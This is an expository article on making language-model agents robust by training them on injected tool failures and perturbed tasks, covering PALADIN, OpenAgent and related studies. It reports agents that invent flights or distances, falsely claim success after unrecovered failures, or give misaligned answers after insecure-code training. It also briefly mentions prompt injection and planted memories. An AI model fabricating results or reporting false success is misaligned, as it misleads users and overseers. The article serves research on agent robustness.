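# Training language model agents on weakened or perturbed tasks to make them robust to later failures

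## What it means to expose an agent to weakened problems

A language model agent is a language model that works through a task in steps, calling software tools and reading what they return. Such agents book travel, edit code and answer customers, but they often fail when a tool returns an error, a user gives an unclear instruction, or a web page contains a prompt injection, meaning malicious instructions hidden in material the agent reads. One proposed remedy is pre-exposure, in which developers expose the agent to mild, simplified or simulated versions of these problems before deployment, either in training or through records placed in its memory. They hope the agent will then handle the real problems better. Most of the work on agents dates from 2025 and 2026, but the idea was used earlier in robotics, image recognition and the psychology of persuasion.

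### The agent loop

An agent consists of a language model, which writes text, and a surrounding program, which manages what the model reads, runs its tool calls and determines when the work ends. *ProbeAgent* (Huang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) calls this program the harness. The model reads an instruction and writes a tool call. The harness runs the call and adds the tool's output to the text so far. The model then reads the longer text and writes the next step, which may be another call, a question to the user or a final answer. One complete attempt at a task is called a rollout, or trajectory.

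Suppose a user asks an agent to book the cheapest direct flight from Lisbon to Oslo on Friday, for at most 250 euros. The agent calls its flight search tool, which normally returns a list of flights. The agent then picks one, books it and reports the result. This time the search tool returns only the message "Tool execution timed out", although the flight can still be booked. The agent may call the tool again or try another airline's search. It may also tell the user that no booking can be made, or report a flight that it never found.

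Researchers often write this loop as a partially observable Markov decision process, a mathematical model of acting step by step on incomplete information. In the notation of *Learning to Act under Noise* (Chen, Cai and colleagues, 2026), the environment has a state at step t, but the agent receives only an observation of it, o_t. The agent chooses an action a_t, a transition rule produces the next state and observation, and a reward scores the outcome. The timeout is hard to handle because the agent sees the message but not the state of the server. The server may answer in ten seconds or be down for the day, and the agent has to act to find out which.

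In *Hell or High Water*, Wang, Hager and colleagues (2025) distinguish external errors, which arise for reasons beyond the agent's control, such as a timeout, from internal errors, such as passing the wrong date to the search tool. To study external errors, they built 830 questions, each of which an agent can answer through at least two separate routes of function calls, and then disabled the function the agent first used to try to solve the question. Every model they tested lost accuracy, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, which newer models have since replaced. The models could often identify the right function, but when it failed they often did not pursue another route.

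### Failures and failure patterns

If the booking agent gives up after one timeout, that single failure may be due to chance or to something specific to the task. A failure pattern is a mistake that recurs across different tasks for the same reason, such as giving up after a timeout regardless of what the tool was for. The distinction matters for pre-exposure because practicing on a one-off failure does little to help the agent with the next task.

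Huang and colleagues' system, ProbeAgent, distinguishes the two by testing whether an error recurs in similar tasks. For each failed rollout, a language model identifies the wrong or missing action, the point in the task where it occurred, the condition that triggered it, and the step that would have corrected it. ProbeAgent then builds sibling tasks, which keep the trigger but change the domain, the data, the tools or the output format. A sibling of the Lisbon booking might be to find an available hospital appointment using a calendar tool that times out on the first call. The same agent attempts the siblings, and a language model judges whether the error recurs. ProbeAgent classes the error as a behaviour of the agent if it recurs in at least two thirds of the siblings, with a minimum of three siblings.

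ProbeAgent proposed 239 explanations in this part of the study and tested 119 of them on siblings before the search budget ran out. For 25 of these, it tested fewer than three siblings, too few for a verdict. Among the other 94, the error recurred in no siblings in 48 cases, in too few siblings in 26, and often enough to count as the agent's behaviour in 20. About one in five of these explanations therefore held up, although each had looked plausible when the model wrote it. These figures suggest that a good part of any training material built directly from individual failures will address accidents.

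Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *DeepEdu-F*, report a count that looks much more favourable. They followed an agent through 500 tasks from Formula, a financial reasoning benchmark, while a second component added written lessons to the agent's instructions. The agent failed 142 tasks, each failure confirmed against the correct answer. Of these failures, 115 (81.0%) resembled at least one later failure, 73 resembled at least five, and 17 resembled at least twenty.

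The two results conflict less than they seem to. Nguyen and colleagues counted two failures as related when their written descriptions and diagnoses were close in meaning (a similarity above 0.8 between numerical representations of the texts). All the tasks came from one benchmark, so some similarity was expected, and two similar diagnoses can still have different causes. ProbeAgent deliberately changed the surroundings and ran the agent again, which is a harder test. The DeepEdu-F count still shows that similar errors recurred over a run of similar tasks, even with lessons added in between.

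### What "weakened" can mean

A weakened problem is one made milder, easier or harmless so that the agent can face it and still succeed. The term covers three different procedures.

One way to weaken a problem is to make the fault milder or rarer. For example, the search tool might time out once and work on the second call, or time out in only one rollout out of ten, while the request to book a flight to Oslo stays the same. Chen and colleagues use this approach, raising the amount of noise as training goes on. *AgentNoiseBench* (2026), a benchmark of agents under noisy conditions, also recommends starting with manageable noise and raising its intensity, diversity and unpredictability as the agent improves.

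Another way to weaken a problem is to make the task easier without changing the tools. An agent that cannot rebook a three-leg journey under an airline's refund rules might start with a one-leg journey under the same rules. Nothing malfunctions, so the agent's difficulty comes from the task.

The danger can also be only recorded or simulated. A case study in *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes an experiment in which Peigné and colleagues simulated a chemical laboratory run by seven agents and planted in each agent's memory a fictitious conversation where it had refused a malicious prompt. Such a prompt can be as malicious as a real one, but it is harmless because, in the record, the encounter is over and the agent has already refused.

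Evidence for one of these procedures is weak evidence for the others because they work differently. Practice with brief timeouts trains the agent to recover from broken tools, practice on short journeys trains the underlying skill, and a planted memory gives the agent an example to follow without any practice.

Perturbing a task is different from weakening it, and can seem like the opposite. A perturbation is a deliberate change to a task, its tools or their outputs that makes failure more likely while the task stays solvable. Whether it counts as an added difficulty or a weakened problem depends on the comparison. A timeout on the first search makes a task harder than its clean version, which has no perturbations, but it is a milder problem than a search service that stays down all afternoon.

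Two existing benchmarks inject failures of different severity. *AgentRobustBench* (Zhou, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) replaces the result of the agent's first tool call with a temporary error and gives full credit if the agent then makes the right call. Wang and colleagues keep the disabled function disabled, so the agent has to find another route instead of calling it again. For the booking agent, the temporary error is clearly the milder problem, even though Zhou and colleagues inject it in every test of this kind.

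A perturbation counts as a mild dose if it is less severe or less frequent than the trouble the agent will meet in use, and if the agent can already overcome it some of the time. In psychology, *Inoculating Against Fake News About COVID-19* similarly describes a weakened challenge as one too weak to change a person's position but strong enough to trigger protective responses such as critical thinking. Whether a dose is mild also depends on the model, since a fault that defeats a small model may barely affect a large one. Some perturbations are unsuitable at any strength because the agent can do everything right and still fail. If the search tool returns a false price and no other source could reveal the error, training would penalise the agent for bad luck. Chen and colleagues guard against one form of this problem when they make a user vague or inconsistent. They keep the user's underlying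 goal fixed so that the task remains solvable and the reward remains meaningful.

### How exposure changes the agent

Supervised fine-tuning is further training in which a model learns to imitate examples. For the booking agent, developers would collect rollouts in which the search tool times out and the agent recovers well, then train the model to reproduce the agent's steps. A person, a stronger model or a script has to supply the good recoveries. The model can therefore learn a response it would never have found alone, but it trains only on the responses collected.

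In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, and training makes it more likely to repeat what earned more reward. For a booking task, for example, the developer builds an environment in which the search tool sometimes times out, and a checker that recognises a valid booking. The agent has to find a way to recover from the timeouts without being shown one.

A widely used method is GRPO, short for Group Relative Policy Optimization, which scores each rollout against the average of a group of rollouts on the same task. Chen and colleagues give the score, known as the advantage, as

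Â_i = (r_i − μ) / σ

where r_i is the reward of rollout i, μ is the mean reward of the group and σ is its standard deviation. Take four attempts at the Lisbon booking, all with a timeout on the first search. One attempt calls the tool again and books the flight, for a reward of 1. Two give up and one invents a flight, for a reward of 0 each. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. The successful rollout receives an advantage of 0.75 / 0.43, or about +1.73, and each of the others receives −0.25 / 0.43, or about −0.58. Training then makes the steps of the successful rollout more probable and the steps of the other three less probable. A further rule, clipping, limits how far one update can push these probabilities, so a single lucky rollout cannot change the model drastically.

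If two of the four attempts had succeeded, the mean and standard deviation would both be 0.5, and the advantages would be +1 for each success and −1 for each failure. A success therefore counts for more when it is rare. If all four attempts fail or all four succeed, every reward equals the mean, every advantage is zero, and the model learns nothing from the group. *SENTINEL* (2026), which trains agents on generated tasks aimed at their weaknesses, reports that on a fixed pool of tasks, a growing share of groups provides no signal as the agent improves. For GRPO, a mild dose can therefore be defined fairly exactly as a fault strong enough that some rollouts fail but weak enough that some succeed.

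Pre-exposure through memory adds a record of an earlier problem to what the model reads before it acts. It involves no training, so the model's parameters stay the same.

### Origins of the idea

The closest precedent for training agents on weakened problems is domain randomization in robotics. Simulators make robot training inexpensive, but they never match the real world exactly. In *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks*, Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017) made the simulator less realistic and more varied. They reasoned that, with enough variation in simulation, the real world may appear to the model as one more variation. Their object detector, trained only on simulated images with random, non-realistic textures, located real objects to within 1.5 centimetres. In *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*, Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2019) used an algorithm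 that generated increasingly difficult randomized environments. A robot hand whose controller had trained only in simulation then solved the cube. Zhou and colleagues apply the method to tool use, replacing sensor noise with typing errors, faulty motors with temporary tool errors, and physical clutter with superfluous tools.

Adversarial training comes from image recognition. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) dealt with inputs that models misclassify even though they differ only slightly from correctly classified ones, and it introduced a way of generating them fast enough to train on. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) recast the problem as robust optimization, which means training against the worst alteration an attacker could choose within a set limit. Such alterations are small but as harmful as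 their size allows, so "weakened" describes them poorly. The difference matters for agents too, because a prompt injection is carefully written to make the agent misbehave, while a timeout can occur at random.

The medical vocabulary comes from psychology. McGuire (1961), in *The Effectiveness of Supportive and Refutational Defenses in Immunizing and Restoring Beliefs*, likened a person who has never heard a belief challenged to someone raised in a germ-free environment. In the experiment, 168 students read short texts about health beliefs that nearly everyone accepted, such as that people should brush their teeth after every meal. Some texts presented two counterarguments and refuted them. Other texts then attacked the belief. On a 15-point scale, belief averaged 12.44 with neither defence nor attack, and 9.94 after an attack alone. It averaged 12.16 among students who had first read refutations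 of the same arguments the attack used. When the attack used new arguments, the refutations gave almost no protection, and belief averaged 9.96.

That last figure needs some care, because two earlier studies had found considerable protection against new arguments. Both had left time between defence and attack, two days in one case and a week in the other, and McGuire suspected that people needed the interval to find further support for their beliefs. *Psychological inoculation against problematic social media use among adolescents* still describes the findings on same and different arguments as mixed.

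Later researchers tried to inoculate people against manipulation techniques in general. Roozenbeek, Traberg and van der Linden (2022), in *Technique-based inoculation against real-world misinformation*, tested a 15-minute browser game in which players build a fake news business. After playing, people rated real misinformation that used the game's techniques as less reliable, by 0.37 standard deviations. For false headlines that did not use those techniques, the improvement was only 0.10. These two results come from separate experiments with differently worded questions, so they can be compared only roughly. Trust in genuine news also fell by 0.10, though the study used just two genuine posts and only one showed a clear drop. It is also uncertain whether such effects carry over to ordinary life. Wang, Phillips and colleagues (2025), in *Limited effectiveness of psychological inoculation against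 misinformation in a social media feed*, note good evidence that inoculation improves recognition when people are questioned directly, but say it had been unclear whether this transfers to spontaneous detection. They report limited effectiveness.

Raza, Qureshi and colleagues (2025), in *Just as Humans Need Vaccines, So Do Models*, base what they call model immunization on inoculation theory. They fine-tuned four small language models on truthful question-and-answer pairs mixed with a 5% share of false claims, each labelled as false and paired with a correction. The claims keep their original wording, and the label makes them harmless. On average, the models' rejection rate for unseen false claims rose from 45.8% to 76.0%. After training on health claims alone, rejection was 84.2% for health and averaged 65.2% for politics and science. The comparison gives no figure for the same domains before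 training, so it is hard to say how much of the 65.2% is transfer. Scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell by half a point on average with the 5% share of false claims. In one model, a 20% share lowered them from 58.4 to 55.2. These models only answered questions, without tools or multi-step tasks, so the result is a precedent for work on agents but not yet evidence about them.

Despite its name, inoculation prompting differs from pre-exposure in that it aims to stop a model from picking up a bad habit from its training data, whereas pre-exposure aims to teach a response to trouble from outside. In two 2025 papers, both titled *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues and Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues add an instruction to the training data that requests an unwanted trait, so that the trait does not appear later when the instruction is absent. Tan and colleagues trained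 a model on answers written in Spanish and in capital letters, under the instruction "You always speak in Spanish". Without the instruction, the model answered in English and still often used capitals. The suppression is incomplete. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) reports that GPT-4.1 models trained on insecure code with such an instruction still gave misaligned answers under various other system prompts, including benign ones.

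### Three tests of pre-exposure

The human studies show why a single success rate is not enough. Protection against familiar arguments, protection against unfamiliar ones and trust in honest news can each change by a different amount, and the same is true of agents.

Same-type transfer means that an agent exposed to one kind of failure handles that kind better on new tasks. If the booking agent practised on timeouts in flight searches, developers can test it on a timeout in a hotel search or a hospital calendar. They must use held-out tasks, which are kept out of training and memory and used only for testing, since otherwise the agent may have memorised the answer. ProbeAgent's sibling tasks have the right form for this because they keep the trigger and change the surroundings.

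Cross-type transfer is better handling of a kind of failure the agent was never exposed to. Whether an improvement counts as cross-type transfer depends on how failures are divided into types. Zhou and colleagues list timeouts, rate limits and server errors as separate types, but calling the tool again can fix all three. An agent that trained on timeouts can therefore handle rate limits without learning a new skill. Handling a prompt injection requires nearly the opposite response, because the agent has to distrust something a tool has successfully returned. How much the remedies differ is therefore a better measure of how impressive a transfer is than the number of types listed. Zhou and colleagues separate their training and test failures fairly widely. They train on altered queries and tool descriptions, duplicate tools and misleading cost or speed information, and withhold all runtime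 errors for the test.

Testing an agent on clean tasks shows whether the exposure has harmed its ordinary work. A booking agent trained too much on timeouts might repeat searches that had already succeeded, and one trained on attacks might refuse a harmless request from a hotel website. Performance on clean tasks may also improve, because any extra training can help an agent. The fair comparison is therefore with an agent that received the same amount of training on clean tasks. If the comparison is with the untrained model, gains that came from practice alone could be mistaken for an effect of the perturbations. Zhou and colleagues used the same code and the same three-billion-parameter model for both agents, training one on about 4,000 clean examples and the other on about 4,000 perturbed ones.

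## PALADIN, fine-tuning on injected tool failures with recoveries

*PALADIN* uses imitation to teach agents to recover from broken tools. Vuddanti, Shah and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four open-weight language models on more than 50,000 trajectories, most of which contain a tool failure followed by a recovery written by GPT-5. The trained agent also consults a small bank of stored failures while it works. Recovery rates rose steeply for all four models, but much of the rise depends on the bank.

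### From a clean trajectory to a repaired one

PALADIN starts from ToolBench, a collection of tool-use tasks built on real web services, with records of agents attempting them. A parser splits each record into the task, the available tools, the conversation and any error signal. To inject a failure, a program specifies the type of error, its form (such as a server error or a truncated response) and the turn at which it occurs. The pipeline then cuts the record at the first failure and gives GPT-5, which acts as the teacher, the task, the tool descriptions, the conversation so far and the error, along with advice from a recovery dictionary. GPT-5 uses these to write a new ending.

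In the clean trajectory for the flight from Lisbon to Oslo, the search returns a list of flights and the agent books one. The program injects a timeout into the search, and the pipeline discards everything after the timeout message, including the list and the booking. GPT-5 then writes a step that begins with the tag "Recovery:", in which the agent notes that the search timed out, checks that the cities and date were correct, waits briefly and calls the tool again. The second call returns the list, and the agent completes the booking. In another variant, the search might return a garbled list, and the agent would check the format and request the data again or switch to another tool. One clean trajectory can therefore yield several training examples.

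About 80% of the training data is made up of these repaired trajectories. The rest are clean trajectories, which Vuddanti and colleagues included so that the models would keep their ordinary skill with tools.

The recovery dictionary pairs more than 55 failures with responses that the team compiled from developer forums, software documentation, engineering blogs and research. The right response depends on the failure, so an agent has to learn more than retrying. If a server is overloaded, the agent should wait and retry, with longer pauses each time. If a resource does not exist, it should check the address and then try another tool. If it lacks permission, it should stop and report this, because retrying changes nothing.

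### The seven error classes

Vuddanti and colleagues sort failures into seven classes: invented tools, invented arguments, invalid tool calls, partial execution, invented tool outputs, faulty intermediate reasoning, and failures in handling an earlier error, such as endless retries. They attribute these classes to ToolScan, a benchmark of tool-use errors, but ToolScan's own list is different. Kokane, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *ToolScan*, distinguish the following:

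- too few calls to complete the task
- a wrong or missing argument value
- an invented argument name
- an argument of the wrong type
- the same call repeated needlessly
- an invented function name
- an invalid format

All seven classes are mistakes by the model, and Kokane and colleagues ran each call several times to keep unreliable servers from distorting the scores. ToolScan's list therefore has no class for timeouts, and in PALADIN's version a timeout fits at best under invalid tool calls. But most of the dictionary entries that Vuddanti and colleagues print are faults reported by a server. Covering all seven classes therefore reveals little about how many kinds of outage the agent has encountered.

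Kokane and colleagues also found that smaller models without special training in tool use often repeated a failing call, even when told not to. Retrying is the right response to many timeouts, but it is also a common failure pattern, so a training set needs examples in which the agent does something else.

### What the training optimises

The team used LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that leaves the original parameters unchanged and trains small matrices added to them. The loss, which training reduces, is

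L_PALADIN = L_SFT + λ L_rec

L_SFT is the usual penalty in supervised fine-tuning. It is large when the model gives a low probability to the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a successful trajectory. L_rec is the same penalty, computed only on tokens that follow a "Recovery:" tag, and λ sets its weight. If a repaired trajectory counts towards both terms, each recovery token weighs 1 + λ times as much as an ordinary one. With λ = 1, for example, a poor prediction in the retry would add twice as much to the total penalty as an equally poor one in the first search.

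This extra weight helps only if the tags are in the right places. Vuddanti and colleagues print a sample trajectory about Nike's Instagram account in which the tagged step follows a tool response with an empty error field and looks like an ordinary next step. We can't tell from one sample how common this is.

The formal goal of PALADIN is to find the agent that maximises the expected value of

TSR − α · CSR

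where α is a weight. TSR, the task success rate, is the number of successful tasks divided by the number of all tasks. CSR, the "catastrophic success rate", concerns hallucinated successes, in which the agent reports success after a failure that it did not overcome. Vuddanti and colleagues define it as

CSR = 1 − (hallucinated successes / total failures)

A high CSR is therefore good, and subtracting it would favour agents that make false reports. The formula makes sense only if CSR here means the share of hallucinated successes. The error does not affect training, because neither quantity appears in the loss. The model learns to copy GPT-5's recoveries and gets no reward for completing the task.

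PALADIN also reports a recovery rate, which is the number of failures the agent recovered from divided by the number it encountered, and an efficiency score, which is 1 divided by the average number of steps per task.

When a tool call fails during use, PALADIN finds the stored failure most similar to the error and carries out the recovery action attached to it. For the Lisbon search, the closest match would probably be the stored request timeout, and the action would be to retry, waiting longer each time. PALADIN thus combines exposure through training with a simple kind of exposure through memory.

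### Recovery with and without the stored failures

The main test, PaladinEval, combines prompts from ToolBench's evaluation set with injected errors. Vuddanti and colleagues compared PALADIN with the untrained models and three other methods. The ToolBench agent was trained only on successful trajectories, and ToolReflect was trained on pairs of faulty and corrected tool calls. In their version of CRITIC, a second model flags errors and the agent chooses from prepared recovery actions, which are available 70% of the time. The table gives recovery rates in per cent. It omits ToolReflect, which scored between 56% and 87%.

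| Model | Untrained | Trained on successes only | CRITIC | PALADIN without stored failures | PALADIN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 21.8 | 49.2 | 63.4 | 48.6 | 79.8 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 23.8 | 32.8 | 76.3 | 61.4 | 89.7 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 37.7 | 33.5 | 81.7 | 73.3 | 94.7 |
| AM-Thinking V1 | 49.9 | 51.4 | 89.9 | 81.2 | 96.1 |

With PALADIN, all four models succeeded on 78% to 81% of tasks, up from 17.5% for untrained Llama and 52.9% for untrained AM-Thinking. False reports of success also became rarer, falling from 82.4% of failures to 19.3% for Llama. These results test same-type transfer, since the tasks are new but the errors come from the same collection as the training errors. Recovery rates were similar, at 73% to 93%, on ToolReflectEval, which takes its prompts from another benchmark.

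Without the bank of stored failures, Llama had a recovery rate of 48.6% after fine-tuning on recoveries, against 49.2% after fine-tuning on successes only, so the bank accounts for PALADIN's whole advantage on that model. For the other three models, the recovery data added between 29 and 40 points. The gain in task success from training on recoveries looks smaller. Without the bank, Gemma completed 57.3% of tasks, against 57.4% after training on successes only, and Qwen completed 66.3%, against 60.4%. CRITIC, which supplies remedies during the task, had a higher recovery rate than PALADIN without its bank in all four models. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from having the right remedy available when the error occurs.

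The absolute figures warrant caution because GPT-5 wrote the training recoveries, simulated the tools and graded the results against guidelines that list the expected recovery for each error. PALADIN's agents may score well partly because they learned the responses the grader rewards. A recovery also does not always complete the task, since the expected response to a missing permission is to stop and report it. Differences of a few points mean little because the reported figures are inconsistent. Gemma's task success is 78.4% in the main results and 87.4% in the accompanying text, while the *PALADIN* project page lists 91% without naming the underlying model.

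PaladinEval includes some clean tasks to check competence, but Vuddanti and colleagues give no separate score for them, so it is unknown whether the training hurts performance on clean tasks. The efficiency scores imply that the average number of steps rose from about 2.3 to 3.1 for Llama and fell from about 3.2 to 2.8 for Qwen. These figures are hard to interpret because an untrained agent that gives up at the first error also uses few steps.

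### Unseen errors and unseen tools

To test whether recovery skills transfer to new types of error, the team took unused ToolBench prompts and injected errors absent from the recovery dictionary. The recovery rate fell from 79.8% to 71.6% for Llama, from 89.8% to 87.4% for Gemma, from 94.7% to 91.4% for Qwen and from 96.1% to 93.4% for AM-Thinking. On average, the models kept 95.2% of their usual recovery rate.

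In the abstract, Vuddanti and colleagues attribute this 95.2% to unseen tools, but it matches the average for unseen errors. For a separate test on unseen tools with familiar classes of error, they report only that a large fraction of the recovery performance carried over. Handling of malformed outputs transferred well. Most of the remaining failures involved logging in to a particular service or collecting results spread over several pages. This is weak evidence of same-type transfer because they give no figures.

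The result on unseen errors is stronger, but the new errors may still have had familiar remedies, such as waiting or changing tools. The agent could also still look up the nearest known error in the bank. There is no score for untrained or success-only agents on the same errors, so it is impossible to tell how much of the 71.6% to 93.4% is due to PALADIN.

### Whether the failure or the recovery does the teaching

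A repaired trajectory contains both a failure and a good response to it, and in principle either could be what helps. Vuddanti and colleagues trained agents on the injected failures without the recoveries that GPT-5 wrote. These agents tended to retry once and rarely changed plan or switched tools. Their recovery, task success and CSR were all lower than with the full method. The paper gives no figures for this experiment, so it shows the direction of the effect but not its size.

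*Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that operate desktop programs by reading screenshots, starting them in the middle of tasks where an earlier mistake was still uncorrected. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B recovered in 0.35% of cases before further training. Training on successful trajectories left that figure unchanged, while training on the same number of tokens of recovery trajectories raised it to 10.33%. On tasks started from the beginning, the model succeeded 24.5% of the time after recovery training and 13.8% after training on successful trajectories. PALADIN lacks a fair comparison like this one on ordinary tasks, where recovery training did no visible harm. However, the model still left about nine in ten mistakes uncorrected, and it made no progress when the original error was 20 or more steps back.

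When a search times out, the agent's call was correct and the model can safely learn to reproduce it, but if the agent made the mistake itself, ordinary fine-tuning would train the model to repeat it. *RS-Claw-Evolution*, a 2026 project on agents that analyse satellite data, includes this kind of fine-tuning as a comparison, in which the model learns both the correct steps and the errors made while exploring.

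In *ReTerm*, Xie, Feng and colleagues (2026) avoid the problem when training command-line agents. Their model reads the whole failed attempt, but the loss covers only the recovery that a stronger model wrote afterwards, so the model is trained to copy the recovery and not the failure. They also argue that errors designed by hand may not resemble the ones an agent makes itself. This objection applies less to PALADIN's timeouts, which come from the tool, and some later work addresses it by collecting failures from real logs.

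The clearest numbers on failures without recoveries come from robotics. LEAF is a benchmark of 40 simulated tasks for a robot arm, each with a hidden trap. In one, a card lies so flat that the gripper cannot pick it up from above and has to slide it to an edge first. In *LEAF*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and an instruction directly into arm movements. The baseline used 511 successful demonstrations. In a further experiment, they kept the total amount of training the same but added failed attempts, labeled every trajectory "Outcome: success" or "Outcome: failure", and requested a success at test time.

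Success within three attempts fell in every comparison. On 31 held-out cases, the model π0.5 went from 5 solved to 3 after 30,000 training steps, and from 7 to 2 after 50,000. The other model, DM0.5-MEM, went from 6 to 1. Success on the 62 training cases also fell, for instance from 14 to 5 for π0.5 at 30,000 steps. These numbers are small, and first-attempt success on held-out cases rose from 2 to 3 in one comparison.

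Xie, Zhang and colleagues do not claim to have found the cause. With a fixed budget, every failed attempt replaces a successful one, so the models saw fewer good demonstrations. The loss could be large, since failures outnumber successes by more than two to one in LEAF's full set of recordings, although the mix in this experiment may have differed. Comparing training on successful demonstrations alone with training on the same number plus failures would show whether the failures themselves do harm.

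The LEAF experiment differs from PALADIN in several other ways. Its failed attempts are labeled but not corrected, so the model can learn which movements led to failure without learning what to do next. PALADIN's trajectories continue past the failure to a good response. LEAF's robot models have to produce precise movements 20 times a second, while PALADIN's models write text and were probably trained on text about server errors before fine-tuning. LEAF's traps are also hidden, whereas a tool error usually arrives with a message that names the problem. Xie, Zhang and colleagues found that revealing the hidden cause raised recovery from 43% to 93% in a separate experiment with a general-purpose agent, Claude Opus 5.5.

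LEAF is therefore poor evidence about how well PALADIN works, but it is relevant to the narrower question of whether labelled failures can replace demonstrated recoveries. An earlier experiment with language models suggests the same answer. *Learning to Learn Faster from Human Feedback with Language Model Predictive Control* (2024) trained models on chat sessions in which people taught robots new behaviour. Training on both successful and failed sessions gave worse results than training on successful ones alone, and labelling the sessions as successes or failures made almost no difference. The researchers suspected that the model blended the two kinds of session when it generated new ones.

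*EgoRecovery* (2026) trained robot policies on human demonstrations of recovering from failures, and the policies reached an average recovery success of 85.0%. Mixing the same data directly into training gave 71.2%. Removing the mask that separates corrective movements from ordinary ones lowered the full method's result to 55.0%, so the gain depended on marking which part of each demonstration was the correction.

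## OpenAgent, fine-tuning on perturbed tool-use examples

PALADIN mainly prepares agents for tools that break, but working tools can also change, for example when a developer renames one or changes the format of its results. *Can Agents Generalize to the Open World?* (Wu, Lv et al., 2026) measured how well agents trained under fixed conditions cope with such changes, then added similar changes to the training data. This helped a great deal, but mostly with the kinds of change that resembled those in training.

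### Four kinds of shift

Wu and colleagues describe an agent by the queries it receives, the actions its tools allow, the observations the tools return, and the policy by which it chooses its next step. They use the name OpenAgent for the situation in which queries, actions or observations differ between training and use. To study it, they built a simulated map service with 12 tools and data on real places in Beijing. They replaced the names and phone numbers with random ones, so that a model could not answer from memory. They distinguish four shifts:

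- **Query shift:** the user words the request differently. A request to "calculate the distance in meters" between two points becomes a question about the "meter gap" between them.
- **Action shift:** the tools change. The tool for adult ticket prices gets the meaningless name Tool_r6t7, or it keeps its name but now calculates only service fees.
- **Observation shift:** a tool's output changes. The distance tool returns nothing, or it rejects a call that used to work.
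- **Domain shift:** queries, tools and outputs all change together, but the underlying steps stay the same. The agent looks up clinics and check-up costs instead of places and ticket prices.

The tests also fall into four levels, according to what the agent has to do. Perception tests check whether it understands requests and tools despite surface changes, and interaction tests check whether it adjusts to unexpected feedback. Reasoning tests check whether it can follow changed rules or plan a new sequence of steps. Internalization tests check whether it can apply its method in a new domain and recognise a task it cannot complete. One kind of shift can appear at several levels. For example, renaming a tool and reversing the order in which tools depend on each other are both action shifts, but renaming tests perception and reversal tests reasoning.

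### Agents trained under fixed conditions

The team trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 6,050 tasks of one to six steps and tested it on 880 others about different places. They trained one agent by supervised fine-tuning on successful examples for 800 training steps, and another by reinforcement learning with GRPO for 280. The GRPO reward depended 80% on the answer and 20% on its format. The table gives both agents' final accuracy in per cent. Where Wu and colleagues altered one tool at a time, the figure is the average over those tools.

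| Shift | Change | Level | Fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Clean tasks | – | 82.3 | 91.4 |
| Query | Reworded request | Perception | 78.3 | 74.8 |
| Query | Irrelevant text around the request | Perception | 75.2 | 61.0 |
| Action | Meaningless tool name | Perception | 65.2 | 86.0 |
| Action | Old tool name, new function | Perception | 49.8 | 68.7 |
| Action | New discount rate in a tool's description | Reasoning | 72.7 | 92.4 |
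| Action | Reversed dependencies between tools | Reasoning | 39.7 | 43.6 |
| Observation | New output format | Interaction | 82.2 | 90.5 |
| Observation | Empty result | Interaction | 55.2 | 62.5 |
| Observation | Error that names a replacement tool | Interaction | 57.3 | 89.1 |
| Domain | Medical tasks | Internalization | 59.2 | 87.8 |

The agent trained by reinforcement learning was more robust than the fine-tuned agent in most tests, and its lead was largest when an error message included the name of a replacement tool. In a similar test, the distance tool returned the error "The mode is updated now! Requires mode=3." The agent trained by reinforcement learning repeated the call with mode 3, while the fine-tuned agent invented a meaning for the message and called an unrelated tool.

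Wu and colleagues suspect that fine-tuning on clean demonstrations teaches a model to disregard feedback, because the demonstrations never give it a reason to change course. In reinforcement learning, the agent makes its own mistakes and gets less reward if it ignores the resulting errors. If this explanation is right, this agent had already had some accidental exposure to errors during training.

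However, it lost a third of its accuracy when irrelevant text surrounded the request, falling below the fine-tuned agent. Both agents failed most tasks when the dependencies between tools were reversed, for instance when the agent could look up a phone number from a name but no longer a name from a phone number. The tool descriptions stated the new order, but the agents often followed the old one.

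Both also did badly when a necessary tool failed permanently and no other tool could replace it. The right response is to refuse, which the fine-tuned agent did in only 0.2% of cases. In one example it reported a distance of 10,343.2 metres as if the tool had returned it. The agent trained by reinforcement learning correctly identified the tool as unavailable but then assumed a distance of 10,000 metres. In other attempts it refused, as it should have. Its reward may have encouraged guessing, since every training task had an answer and refusing was never rewarded.

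Wu and colleagues also conclude that robustness declines as training continues. Their results support this for reinforcement learning but not clearly for fine-tuning. When the ticket-price tool kept its name but changed its function, the agent trained by reinforcement learning retained 82% of its clean accuracy after 40 steps and 70% after 280. The fine-tuned agent retained 32% after 200 steps and 50% after 800. The broader contrast between the two agents reappeared when the team replaced the simulated distance tool with a live driving-distance service and retrained both.

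### Perturbing 30% of the examples

The proposed remedy, perturbation-augmented fine-tuning, changes only the training data:

D_PAFT = (1 − α) D_clean ∪ α · G(D_clean)

D_clean is the set of successful examples, G is the procedure that perturbs them, and α is the share of training examples that are perturbed, 0.3 by default. Wu and colleagues perturb the successful examples in three ways.

OpenAgent alters the feedback in training examples by inserting an unexpected tool output and a corrective step. For example, the agent calls the coordinates tool, reads that another tool has replaced it, calls the replacement and receives the coordinates. As in PALADIN, the model learns to imitate the recovery. OpenAgent also makes some tasks unsolvable by inserting a fatal error with no alternative tool, and ends those examples with an explicit refusal. A language model also rewrites tool names and documentation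 with synonyms and small additions, so that the agent has to choose tools by what they do.

The table shows the results after 800 steps. The first three columns of figures give the change in accuracy as a percentage of clean accuracy, and the last gives the share of unsolvable tasks that the agent refused.

| Training examples | Old name, new function | Replacement tool named | Reasoning test | Refusals |
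|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean only | −50.4 | −45.3 | −28.0 | 0.2 |
| All three perturbations | −4.1 | −5.3 | −9.8 | 99.6 |
| Altered feedback only | −30.1 | −3.2 | −27.0 | 1.7 |
| Unsolvable tasks only | −38.9 | −36.5 | −31.7 | 99.2 |
| Rewritten tools only | −14.9 | −34.2 | −10.6 | 2.1 |

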